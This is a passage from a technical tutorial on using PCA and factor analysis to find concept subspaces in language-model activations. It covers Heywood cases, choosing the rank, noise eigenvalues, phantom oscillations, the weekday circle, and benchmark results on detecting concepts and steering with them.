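The factor would have to explain 128% of the first coordinate's variance, leaving a noise variance of −0.28. Since variances cannot be negative, the best valid solution has psi_1 = 0, L = (1, 0.8, 0.8) and noise of 0.36 in the other two coordinates. This is called a *Heywood case*. The factor is now identical to the first coordinate, and the model predicts a covariance of 0.64 between the other two instead of 0.5.

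If EM starts with positive noise variances and non-zero loadings, it never quite reaches such a solution. Once a noise variance is small, each iteration changes it by an amount proportional to its square. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore takes about ten times as many iterations as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, and in this example the later reduction takes several hundred. The log-likelihood hardly changes during these iterations, so the stopping rule usually ends the search before they finish, and the reported noise variance is an arbitrary small number.

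A Heywood case can be a sign of the wrong number of factors. *Maximum-Likelihood Factor Analysis*, an example for the statistics package SAS, fits one, two and three factors to socioeconomic data. Two is almost certainly the right number, and the fits with one and three factors illustrate the numerical problems. In activations, a Heywood case could also mean that a factor is fitting a single outlier coordinate, so the affected coordinate is worth identifying.

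The usual remedy is a *floor*, a small positive minimum for each noise variance. The numerical library NAG uses one. A very low floor prevents numerical failure, but the factor still depends almost entirely on one coordinate. A higher floor, such as 1% of each coordinate's variance, also limits how much any one coordinate can dominate.

A *prior* is a gentler remedy. With an inverse-gamma prior, a standard choice for variances, the M-step replaces its usual estimate r_i of a noise variance with

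(n r_i + 2β) / (n + 2α + 2)

where α and β are positive numbers that the researcher chooses. The result can never be zero, and the prior matters less as n grows. One can also put the prior on the loadings. *Full-information item factor analysis* (1988), which uses EM to fit a related model to answers on tests, found such constraints necessary to suppress Heywood cases.

### Fewer activations than coordinates

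Sundberg notes that the standard maximum likelihood methods assume more observations than variables. Concept data often break this assumption. Appapogu and colleagues generated 100 sentences for each value of a concept, which gave 3,000 for their 30 animals and 700 for the days of the week. Both totals are smaller than the 4,096 coordinates of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, one of their models.

The sample covariance S of n activations has rank at most n − 1, so it has no inverse when n is at most d. EM still runs because it never inverts S, but the likelihood may have no maximum. Robertson and Symons (2007), in *Maximum likelihood factor analysis with rank-deficient sample covariance matrices*, gave the exact conditions under which fitting is feasible in this case. For most concept data, we only need to compare k with n.

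If k is at least n − 1 but less than d, the likelihood has no maximum. The columns of L can span all the centred activations. With such an L, shrinking Psi towards zero makes log det M fall without limit while the trace term stays bounded, so the log-likelihood increases without limit.

If k is n − 2 or less, a maximum normally exists. L has only k columns, so k + 1 noise variances can go to zero together only if the factors reproduce those k + 1 coordinates exactly. This requires the coordinates to be linearly dependent in every activation. The best solution may still be a Heywood case, with up to k noise variances equal to zero.

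Appapogu and colleagues used at most 16 factors and hundreds of sentences, so their data normally satisfy this condition. With 16 factors and only a dozen handwritten prompts, the likelihood would have no maximum.

Exact dependence does sometimes occur. A single coordinate with the same value in every activation makes the likelihood unbounded, because the model can fit that coordinate exactly and the likelihood then grows without limit as its noise variance approaches zero. Low-precision numbers can cause this. In the common bfloat16 format, numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so a massive activation near 400 could look constant in a small dataset. Removing constant and duplicate coordinates before fitting solves this.

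A floor also guarantees that the likelihood has a maximum, because it stops det M from reaching zero. But if the likelihood would otherwise be unbounded, the fit depends on the choice of floor, and a prior has the same weakness.

Using PCA to reduce the number of coordinates before factor analysis does not work, because the PCA scores are uncorrelated. They have no shared variation for the factors to capture, so the model can treat all of their variance as noise.

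### Other routines, and what "EM" can mean

The factor analysis routine in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, does not use the E-step and M-step above. scikit-learn's *_factor_analysis.py*, in version 1.7.2, alternates between the two formulas from the start of this section:

1. Set every noise variance to 1.
2. Divide each centred coordinate by its noise standard deviation.
3. Compute the leading k singular vectors of the result and use them to find the best L for this Psi.
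4. Set each noise variance to the coordinate's variance minus its squared loadings, with a floor of 10^(−12).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the total log-likelihood rises by less than 0.01, or for at most 1,000 iterations.

This procedure can be much faster than EM. If the noise variances in the four-coordinate example start at the coordinates' own variances, the shared loadings are 0.816, 0.943 and 0.981 after the first three iterations, and the fourth coordinate's loading is zero from the first. However, the argument that the likelihood never falls under EM does not apply to this procedure. If the likelihood falls, the stopping rule is satisfied and the routine returns its latest solution.

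The default start can also defeat the purpose of factor analysis. It sets every noise variance to 1, so the first singular vector is PCA's first component. Here that is the fourth coordinate, which gets a loading of 2, leaving noise variances of (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1). After rescaling by these, the fourth coordinate still has a variance of 5, while the shared pattern has only 3.5/1.5 = 2.33. The next iteration therefore gives the same answer, and the routine stops. On data with exactly this covariance, scikit-learn's one-factor solution is the same direction as PCA's.

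The same thing would happen with a rogue dimension. In the earlier example of massive activations, one coordinate had a variance of 7,600 and the other 2,047 each had a variance of 1. No pattern among the others could have a variance above 2,047, so the default start would always assign a factor to the rogue coordinate. This starting point depends on the scale of the coordinates, although the maximum of the likelihood does not. Standardising the data first fixes the problem, as does passing the coordinates' variances to the routine's *noise_variance_init* option.

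*Gradient descent* on the negative log-likelihood is another option, which Shafran and colleagues use for mixtures of factor analysers. It can process the data in small batches, so it suits millions of activations. Optimising the logarithms of the noise variances keeps the variances positive. Unlike EM, gradient descent needs a step size, and a step can lower the likelihood. For a few thousand sentences about one concept, EM is simpler.

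Appapogu and colleagues state that they estimated L, Psi and mu with EM, but they do not name a routine in their description of the method. The term "EM" alone does not identify it, because scikit-learn's documentation has described the same loop in two ways. In the version 0.18 documentation in *factor_analysis.py*, Osendorfer, Gramfort and Engemann described it as EM. The current documentation describes it as an "SVD based approach".

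The choice of starting point could affect their comparison of factor analysis with PCA, in which the two methods scored almost the same. If they used scikit-learn's default start on unstandardised activations, the two subspaces may have been similar partly because of that starting point. The subspaces could also be similar at the true maximum of the likelihood, if the noise is nearly equal in all coordinates. Refitting with the coordinates' own variances as the starting point and comparing the likelihoods would help to tell these explanations apart.

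## How many dimensions there are and which patterns are real

PCA and factor analysis return as many directions as we ask for, even when the data contain only noise. A researcher therefore has to decide how many directions to keep, and whether a shape that appears in them, such as the weekdays arranged in a circle, reflects anything in the model.

### Rules for choosing the rank

The simplest rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. This assumes we know roughly how much of the variance is noise. A *scree plot* shows the eigenvalues in decreasing order, and we keep the components before the point where the curve flattens. This assumes that the noise eigenvalues form a flat tail and that the concept's eigenvalues are clearly larger than those in the tail.

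SOCR, a set of statistics course materials from the University of Michigan, covers three other rules: the broken-stick rule, parallel analysis and cross-validated reconstruction. For the broken-stick rule, we imagine breaking a stick at random into as many pieces as there are coordinates, then ranking the pieces from longest to shortest. We keep a component if its share of the variance is larger than the expected length of the piece with the same rank. With four pieces, the expected lengths are 52%, 27%, 15% and 6% of the stick.

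*Parallel analysis*, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with the one of the same rank in random data of the same size. We keep components until we reach one whose eigenvalue is no larger than its random counterpart. Researchers often make the random data by shuffling each coordinate's values separately across the activations, which preserves the variances but destroys the correlations. The method treats any correlation between coordinates as worth keeping, so a direction that tracks sentence length passes as easily as one that tracks the animal.

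We can use *held-out likelihood* to choose k for factor analysis and probabilistic PCA. We fit the model with different values of k and choose the one that gives unseen activations the highest probability. Plain PCA doesn't assign probabilities to activations, and its reconstruction error on new activations can't rise when we add a direction, so minimising that error would always lead us to the largest k. Cross-validated reconstruction avoids this problem by hiding some coordinates of a new activation and predicting them from the others.

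*Information criteria* score a model without held-out data by subtracting a penalty for each parameter from the log-likelihood. The penalty per parameter is 1 in Akaike's criterion (AIC) and half the logarithm of the number of observations in the Bayesian criterion (BIC). The usual justifications for both assume many more observations than parameters.

These rules can disagree even with unlimited data. In the earlier four-coordinate example, three coordinates share a pattern and the fourth has a large variance of its own. The eigenvalues are 5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

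| Rule | k |
|---|---|
| 90% of the variance | 3 |
| Scree plot | 2 |
| Broken stick | 2 |
| Parallel analysis on standardised data | 1 |
| Held-out likelihood, probabilistic PCA | 2 |
| Held-out likelihood, factor analysis | 1 |

The first two components explain 89.5% of the variance, so a rule that keeps enough components to explain 90% adds an arbitrary third. Parallel analysis and factor analysis count only the shared pattern. Someone who took k = 1 from parallel analysis and then ran PCA on the raw data would keep the wrong direction.

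### How noise produces large eigenvalues

Suppose we have n = 3,000 independent activations with d = 4,096 coordinates, and every coordinate is pure noise with variance 1. All the true eigenvalues are then 1. The sample eigenvalues are very different, because PCA searches thousands of dimensions for the direction in which these particular activations happen to vary most. Random matrix theory puts the largest one near

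(1 + √(d/n))² = (1 + 1.17)² = 4.7

and the smallest non-zero one near 0.03. We would need about 1,760 components to explain 90% of the variance in this noise. *Kaiser's rule*, which keeps every eigenvalue above 1, would keep about 1,520.

Now add a real direction, along which the activations have an extra variance of θ. If θ is below √(d/n), or 1.17, its eigenvalue is lost among those of the noise, and the first component is almost perpendicular to the true direction. Above that threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue is approximately

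(1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ))

and the squared cosine of the angle between the first component and the true direction is approximately

(1 − d/(nθ²)) / (1 + d/(nθ))

For θ = 3, the true variance is 4, but the sample eigenvalue is 5.8. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.58, an angle of about 40 degrees, so PCA has detected a real direction but estimated it poorly. New activations would have a variance of only 2.75 along the estimated direction. Raising the squared cosine to 0.9 would take about 17,000 independent activations.

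The same formulas show how strict each rule is for a single direction in this setting.

| Rule | Smallest θ that the rule accepts |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 1.17 |
| Held-out likelihood, probabilistic PCA | 2.3 |
| AIC | 2.5 |
| BIC | 12 |

Held-out likelihood rejects some directions that parallel analysis detects, because a badly estimated direction can make predictions worse even if it reflects a real pattern. BIC is so strict because one extra factor adds 4,096 parameters. For a subspace meant for steering a model, I would prefer held-out likelihood to the other three, since it measures how well the fitted subspace describes new text.

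These figures assume equal noise in every direction. In real activations the variation within a class is probably uneven, and its largest eigenvalues can be far above 4.7.

### Why 3,000 sentences are not 3,000 samples

The 3,000 animal sentences that Appapogu and colleagues generated cover only 30 animals. The activations for all 100 lion sentences contain the same difference between the lion average and the average over all animals, so together they provide only one observation of that difference. More sentences about the same animals would make each animal's average more accurate but would not increase the number of animals.

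The 3,000 sentences are useful if we only want to know how these 30 animals differ, but if we want directions that also describe other animals, the sample size is closer to 30. If most of the large animals on the list happen to live in Africa, for example, PCA may combine size and habitat in one direction, and more sentences about the same animals won't separate them.

Suppose each animal also differs from the average in its own unsystematic way, with variance 1 in every coordinate. With n = 30, these differences alone produce a largest eigenvalue of about 161, and θ has to exceed 11.7 before a shared direction is detectable. Parallel analysis that shuffles all 3,000 sentences sets a threshold far too low for this question.

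Economists have a similar problem with time series in which each value stays close to the previous one. *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) warns that the eigenvalues of such data can suggest relationships that don't exist.

Centroid PCA, which analyses the average activation for each animal, can also produce false patterns. If the activations were pure noise with variance 1, the 30 averages would still have a variance of about 1.6 along their first component. The sentences for each animal would have a variance of about 1 around their average, so a plot would show some grouping by animal even though the animals do not differ. New sentences would not show this grouping, so it's best to plot sentences that were not used in the fit.

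### Comparing subspaces from different animals

To check the subspace directly, we can fit it again on other animals and use *principal angles* to measure how far it moves. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the kth. If the columns of U and W are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of U^T W are the cosines of these angles. For factor analysis, we first replace the columns of L with perpendicular unit vectors that have the same span.

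If two planes share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the cosines of the principal angles between them are 1 and 0. These angles don't depend on the order or sign of the components, or on how they are rotated within each plane.

The check could run as follows:

1. Split the 30 animals at random into two groups of 15.
2. Fit a subspace to each group and compute the principal angles.
3. Repeat with other random splits.
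4. Repeat again with all the animals in both groups but different sentences.

If the subspaces agree in step 4 but not in step 3, using more animals would help, but using more sentences would not. For comparison, two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 0.002. Estimates can be poor even when their squared cosine is well above this. For example, if two independent samples each give a direction whose squared cosine with the true direction is 0.58, the cosine between the two estimates is also about 0.58, which is an angle of 54 degrees.

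A direction can be stable across splits of the data without belonging to the concept. A rogue dimension, or a pattern introduced by the program that generated the sentences, would also appear in every split.

### Transformers with a known number of factors

Nobody knows the true number of dimensions for ANIMALS, so we can't check these rules against it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial data for which they could calculate the true number. Five hidden processes ran in parallel, and each combination of their outputs became a single token from a vocabulary of 433, with nothing in the data to mark the token's five parts.

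To predict the next token, a model must track the likely state of each process. Each state has three coordinates with one constraint, like three probabilities that add up to 1, so it varies in two dimensions. If the model tracks the processes separately, it needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. If it tracks every combination of states, it needs 3^5 − 1 = 242.

Shai and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. Separate tracking would require 10 components and joint tracking would require 135. The trained model needed 11, down from about 100 before training. Their main model had only 120 coordinates, too few for joint tracking. Larger models with 480 coordinates gave similar results and are more convincing evidence because they had room for either.

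They also varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, and ran PCA on the resulting activations. After training, the five subspaces needed a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped only slightly.

The 95% rule worked well here because almost nothing except the five processes varied in the data. In ordinary text, the same rule would also count many dimensions unrelated to the concept. The right number can also change during training. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, tracking the processes separately could no longer give the best predictions. The models' activations still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded into more.

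### The circle of weekdays

Even with the right number of dimensions, the shape of the points inside them can be hard to interpret. In the best-known example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and ran PCA on the activations at the name of the day. In many layers, the first two components placed the seven days around a circle in calendar order. If the days had been in random order around a centre, any one plot would have had a 1 in 360 chance of showing calendar order.

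If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, day number α has the coordinates cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7). Engels and colleagues kept the first five principal components and trained a linear probe to map them to these two coordinates. A good fit alone would prove little, because the centred averages for seven days have only six dimensions. Even with five random dimensions out of the six, a probe could reproduce about 83% of the variance of any arrangement, including a circle with the days in the wrong order.

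The stronger evidence comes from interventions. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average, and checked whether the answer changed to match the new day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the first five components, but that comparison is uneven because the five-component version left the rest of the activation intact, and information there about the original day could still influence the answer.

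They also placed activations inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that the angle encodes the day.

These tests show that the plane contains information the model uses, but not that the model adds two days to Monday by turning through two-sevenths of a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from that prompt into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The sum was already present at layer 18, but a circle representing the answer didn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25.

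The circle of weekdays may also not represent the times between one day and the next. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved a day about as much.

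They then moved activations halfway towards the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by more than an hour. When they moved activations steadily around the circle at layer 2, activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days.

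Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. The case is strong for time of day, but they acknowledge that the uneven response comes partly from the model's output scores for the names of the days. The days of the week are also discrete in ordinary language, so a concept such as colour might give a different result.

### Waves without a cycle

PCA can also produce curves and loops from data with no cycle at all. Take four points in which every step goes in a new direction:

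(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1)

The sequence never turns back, and the first and last points are the furthest apart. After centring, PCA gives these scores:

| Point | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The first component rises steadily. The second falls and then returns to its starting value, as if the last point resembled the first. With more points, the first component follows half a cosine wave, the second follows one full wave, and the third follows one and a half waves. Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, and plotting later pairs gives loops.

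These waves appear because neighbouring points are similar and distant ones are not. The direction of greatest variance separates the beginning of the sequence from the end. The second direction has to be uncorrelated with the first, so it separates the middle from both ends. For a long random walk in a space with many dimensions, the first two components explain about 61% and 15% of the variance. Plotted on these two components, the walk looks like a simple curve, although every step went in a new random direction.

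Maxwell Shinn named these patterns "phantom oscillations" in 2023. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on his work, warns that PCA optimises particular statistical properties, which need not match the most intuitive explanation of a plot. Similar patterns had already confused people in other fields. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes wave patterns in a 1994 book on human genetics and in neural network weights as they change during training, and the later papers that explained them.

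Shifted copies of a single pattern have the same effect, as Konstantin (2012) showed in a blog post using 1,000 copies of a random vector, each shifted by a random amount. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derived the connection between principal components and waves for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every location.

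Anyone who runs PCA on activations for the years 1900 to 1999 should therefore expect a curve. Several controls can help to tell a phantom wave from a real cycle:

- Measure the distance between the first and last values in the full activation space. In a real cycle, Sunday is about as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. In the four-point example, the two ends are 1.73 apart and neighbours are 1 apart.
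- Compare the variances of the components. A regular cycle produces pairs of waves with equal variance, whereas the first two components of the four-point example explain 68% and 20%.
- Change the range. If the analysis covers 1950 to 2049 instead, a phantom wave stretches to fit the new range, but a real change at 1970 stays at 1970.
- Run PCA on simulated random walks with steps of the same size. Only features that these walks lack need a further explanation.

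The weekday circle passes the first of these controls. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed route through the seven days' average activations in the full space follows the order of the week. An open sequence of this kind would normally have Monday and Sunday at opposite ends of the first component.

### Circles and curves from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace circles that pass these controls to how often words appear near each other. They found that how often two months appear together, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. This relative frequency is about the same for January and March as for June and August. They call this pattern *translation symmetry*.

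We can see how this leads to a circle by using made-up similarities between days. Suppose each day has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the days next to it, 0.3 with those two days away and 0.2 with those three days away. The table of similarities then has the same pattern in every row, moved along by one place. Sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors of any such table, and a wave with m cycles per week has the eigenvalue

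1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πm/7) + 0.3 cos(4πm/7) + 0.2 cos(6πm/7)]

This gives 1.25 for one cycle, 0.44 for two and 0.20 for three. Each value occurs twice, once for the sine and once for the cosine. Centring removes the constant wave with m = 0. The first two components are therefore the sine and cosine with one cycle per week. They place the days on a circle and explain 66% of the variance. The waves with two and three cycles explain the rest.

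Karkada and colleagues prove this for word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns from the frequencies of word pairs. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as years, their theory predicts an open curve with ripples. The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models, although the proof doesn't cover those models.

They then deleted the information about how often months appear with each other. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, provided May, which has other meanings, was left out. The months can get their positions from the many other words that carry information about the season. For example, *ski* appears more often with December than with August. Adding a handful of highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words from *one* to *seventeen*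 was not.

This makes the circle a real property of the language and the model, but it also means a model could have such a circle without using it to calculate. GPT-2, for example, has circles for days and months but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions from Engels and colleagues correctly.

Choosing k is also harder because a single variable can take up several dimensions. Time of year takes two for its circle and more for its ripples. In the weekday example, two components give the circle, while a 90% threshold keeps five of the six available dimensions, including only one of the last pair of waves.

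## Tests by detection and intervention

A subspace can have the right rank and stay stable across samples without mattering to the model. PCA ranks directions by variance, but a direction's effect depends on what later layers do with it. Suppose the later layers compute a single score, w^T x, and use nothing else from the activation. Moving the activation by one standard deviation along the component u_j changes the score by

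√λ_j × w^T u_j

In the four-coordinate example, the components have variances of 5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Let w be four times the third component. Moving one standard deviation along the first component then leaves the score unchanged, while moving one standard deviation along the third changes it by 2.83. PCA with k = 2 explains 89% of the variance but omits the only component that affects the score.

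### Reading a subspace and changing it

A *detection* test checks whether an activation's scores, U_k^T (x − mu), predict the concept's value in new text. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The scores may also reflect an indirect clue, such as Africa in sentences about lions.

An *intervention* test changes the activation and then runs the rest of the model. The most common version is *patching*, which takes an activation x from one text and x' from another and swaps only the part inside the subspace:

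x_new = x + U_k U_k^T (x' − x)

The mean cancels because it appears in both projections, so the offset doesn't affect this test. If the subspace encodes which animal a sentence is about, patching from a frog sentence into a lion sentence should change the output to fit a frog and leave everything else about it unchanged. A good test includes a prediction of the new output, since almost any large enough change to the activations will damage the old one.

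### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering for 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept's training set had 72 responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model.

For PCA, they centred the activations of the texts that include the concept and took the first component. They also tested linear artificial tomography, Zou and colleagues' method, which instead runs PCA on the differences between paired activations. They paired the activations at random.

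The detection score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, a multiple of the direction was added to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The figures below are averages over the four layers.

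| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| PCA on differences | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
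| PCA on raw activations | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |

PCA's detection scores were 0.714 and 0.712 in the smaller model and 0.559 and 0.622 in the larger one. Its steering scores were 0.107 and 0.083 in the smaller model and 0.128 and 0.104 in the larger one.

Centring explains much of the poor detection. It removes what the texts about a concept share, so the first component describes the largest difference between tokens within those texts. Wu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they ran PCA on texts with and without the concept together. The concept does contribute variance in that case, because two groups of equal size whose means are a distance D apart add D²/4 to the variance along the line between them. Other differences between tokens presumably contributed more.

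The detection test was also fairly easy, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. When only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, as might happen in ordinary text, both versions of PCA got substantially worse.

The linear probe is a good illustration of why detection and intervention need separate tests. It detected concepts almost as well as the difference in means but steered slightly worse than PCA. Suppose a concept c changes only the first coordinate, while some noise n changes two coordinates equally:

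x_1 = c + n

x_2 = n

The direction (1, −1) detects c perfectly because the noise cancels. But changing c moves activations along (1, 0), so steering along (1, −1) also changes the second coordinate, which c does not affect.

All the methods in the table steered much worse than prompting, which scored 0.894. The low scores for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts and filtered them for their effect on the output. With features chosen this way, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that had scored 0.615, but still fell short of prompting.

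*AxBench* allows each method one direction per concept and tests how well it detects whether the concept is present. PCA on sentences about 30 animals is instead meant to find several directions that distinguish one animal from another. The *AxBench* scores are good evidence against using the first component as a detector, but weak evidence about a subspace of this kind. Appapogu and colleagues test such a subspace by sampling from it.

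### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, gave PCA a better chance by using labels to select the components. Their benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a model's computation and change it without changing anything else.

In a multiple-choice question, a model might first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth among choices A to D in one prompt, and second among choices P to S in another. Patching only the position from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer B, while patching only the letter should make it answer Q. The score is the percentage of patches that produce the predicted output.

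For PCA, they learned a mask that selects which components to swap:

x_new = x + U M U^T (x' − x)

U contains the principal components, and M is a diagonal mask of zeros and ones, trained to make the patches succeed. Setting U to the identity matrix gives the same test for raw coordinates, and masks were also trained for the features of sparse autoencoders. The final method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns the directions themselves by rotating the coordinates until patching works. The main text of *MIB* lists PCA among methods that transform activations, but does not state whether the components came from raw activations or from differences.

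The table gives the average score over all layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first five columns of scores are for Llama-3.1 8B, and the last is PCA's score in Gemma-2 2B.

| Variable | Learned rotation | Raw coordinates | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation | PCA, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: answer letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) | 78 (98) |
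| Science questions: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) | 64 (81) |
| Colour questions: answer letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) | 57 (96) |
| Colour questions: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) | 52 (81) |
| Addition: carrying the one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) | 32 (44) |
| City: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) | 63 (70) |
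| City: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) | 47 (53) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) | 50 (56) |

On the colour questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, PCA scored 22 (76) for the letter and 54 (100) for the position. The last task used attention heads in GPT-2 Small and measured the squared error of the predicted change in output, so lower scores are better. For the position of a name, PCA scored 2.24, the learned rotation 2.20 and raw coordinates 2.22. For the name itself, PCA scored 2.33, the learned rotation 2.08 and raw coordinates 2.35.

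PCA came close to the learned rotation on the science questions, but usually did no better than raw coordinates. With enough data, the full set of principal components is just another set of axes for the same space. A variable that lies along one component would be easy to select, but one spread across 50 would be hard to separate from everything else in those components. These scores suggest that principal components rarely line up with the variables Mueller and colleagues tested. The learned rotation did better, but it is the only method that used labels to construct its directions.

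On the colour questions, however, PCA scored lower for the letter than even patching the whole activation. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the roughly 100 training examples were too few. With so few activations, the components cannot span the whole space, and patching them leaves any part of a new activation outside their span unchanged. Raw coordinates do not have this limit, so the result reflects the small sample as well as PCA's choice of directions.

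*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark did better with non-linear methods. Shafran and colleagues report that their mixture of factor analysers beat PCA on the colour questions in Gemma.

### Thirty components for in-context learning

Three studies from 2026 look for subspaces that support *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt.

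Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, studied six models and six tasks, such as giving the capital of a country. For each task, they made 200 prompts, each with five solved examples and one question. They collected the activations of all tokens, scaled each to length one, centred them and computed 30 principal components, which explained 40% to 90% of the variance.

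The small set of prompts inflates this high share. If 30 components were fitted to 200 independent points of pure noise with 4,096 coordinates, they would hold about 20% of the variance in that sample but only 0.7% in new data. Lee and Vijayan had many more activations than prompts, which reduces this problem. But tokens from the same prompt are not independent, and every prompt repeated the same question and answer markers. Thirty components might hold much less of the variance in more varied text.

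They then tested whether simple vector algebra could connect a question to its answer. For each component, they took the scores of the query word, q, the separator, s, and the answer, a, in the 1,000 solved examples and fitted

a = αq + βs + γ

The measure of fit was R², the share of the variance in a that the formula explains. The average of the three highest R² values was between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task. This average was at most 0.02 with shuffled answers, and at most 0.09 when markers from the same prompt replaced the answers.

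These controls rule out chance, but the match could still come from a component that tracks position in the prompt. The query, separator and answer of the fifth example all come late, so their scores on such a component would be close whatever the words were. Shuffling would destroy this match too. A stronger control would compare examples at the same position.

Lee and Vijayan also intervened on the last separator, in five middle layers of four models. They either doubled its scores on the three components with the highest R² or made changes of the same size along the three with the lowest. In three models, changing the high-R² components altered 96–100% of answers, while changing the low-R² components altered 1–25%. In Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 70% and 2% for a person's sport, 72% and 0% for capitals, but only 9% and 6% for a product's company. The high-R² components clearly affect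 the output in most cases. However, any new answer counted as a success, so the test doesn't establish that the model uses these directions for the proposed algebra.

### A subspace shared between layers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a more specific test in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. Their models saw descriptions paired with the words they described, then had to name another object from its description, such as *moon* for "Earth's natural satellite". The descriptions covered 1,854 objects, and the main model was Llama-3.1 70B.

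Xu and colleagues ran PCA on the last-token activations in each layer and kept the components that explain 95% of the variance. They compared these subspaces between layers using principal angles and found that they changed quickly up to about layers 36–40 and then stayed similar.

To find what the later layers share, they used *generalised canonical correlation analysis*. It looks for one table of scores, G, that a linear map can reproduce from every layer:

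minimise Σ_l ‖G − X_l W_l‖², with G^T G = I

X_l contains the centred activations from layer l, and W_l contains that layer's directions. Because G has a fixed size, the method favours agreement between layers over large variance. The directions still need some restriction. With 8,192 coordinates and fewer than 2,000 objects, an unrestricted map could reproduce almost any table of scores perfectly.

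Xu and colleagues then corrupted part of a prompt, patched in the shared subspace from the original prompt, and measured how much of the lost log-probability of the right word this restored. With 24 examples in the prompt, recovery peaked around layers 40–42, at 91% after corrupting descriptions, 88% after corrupting words and 98% after corrupting the question. Patching random subspaces of the same dimension restored far less.

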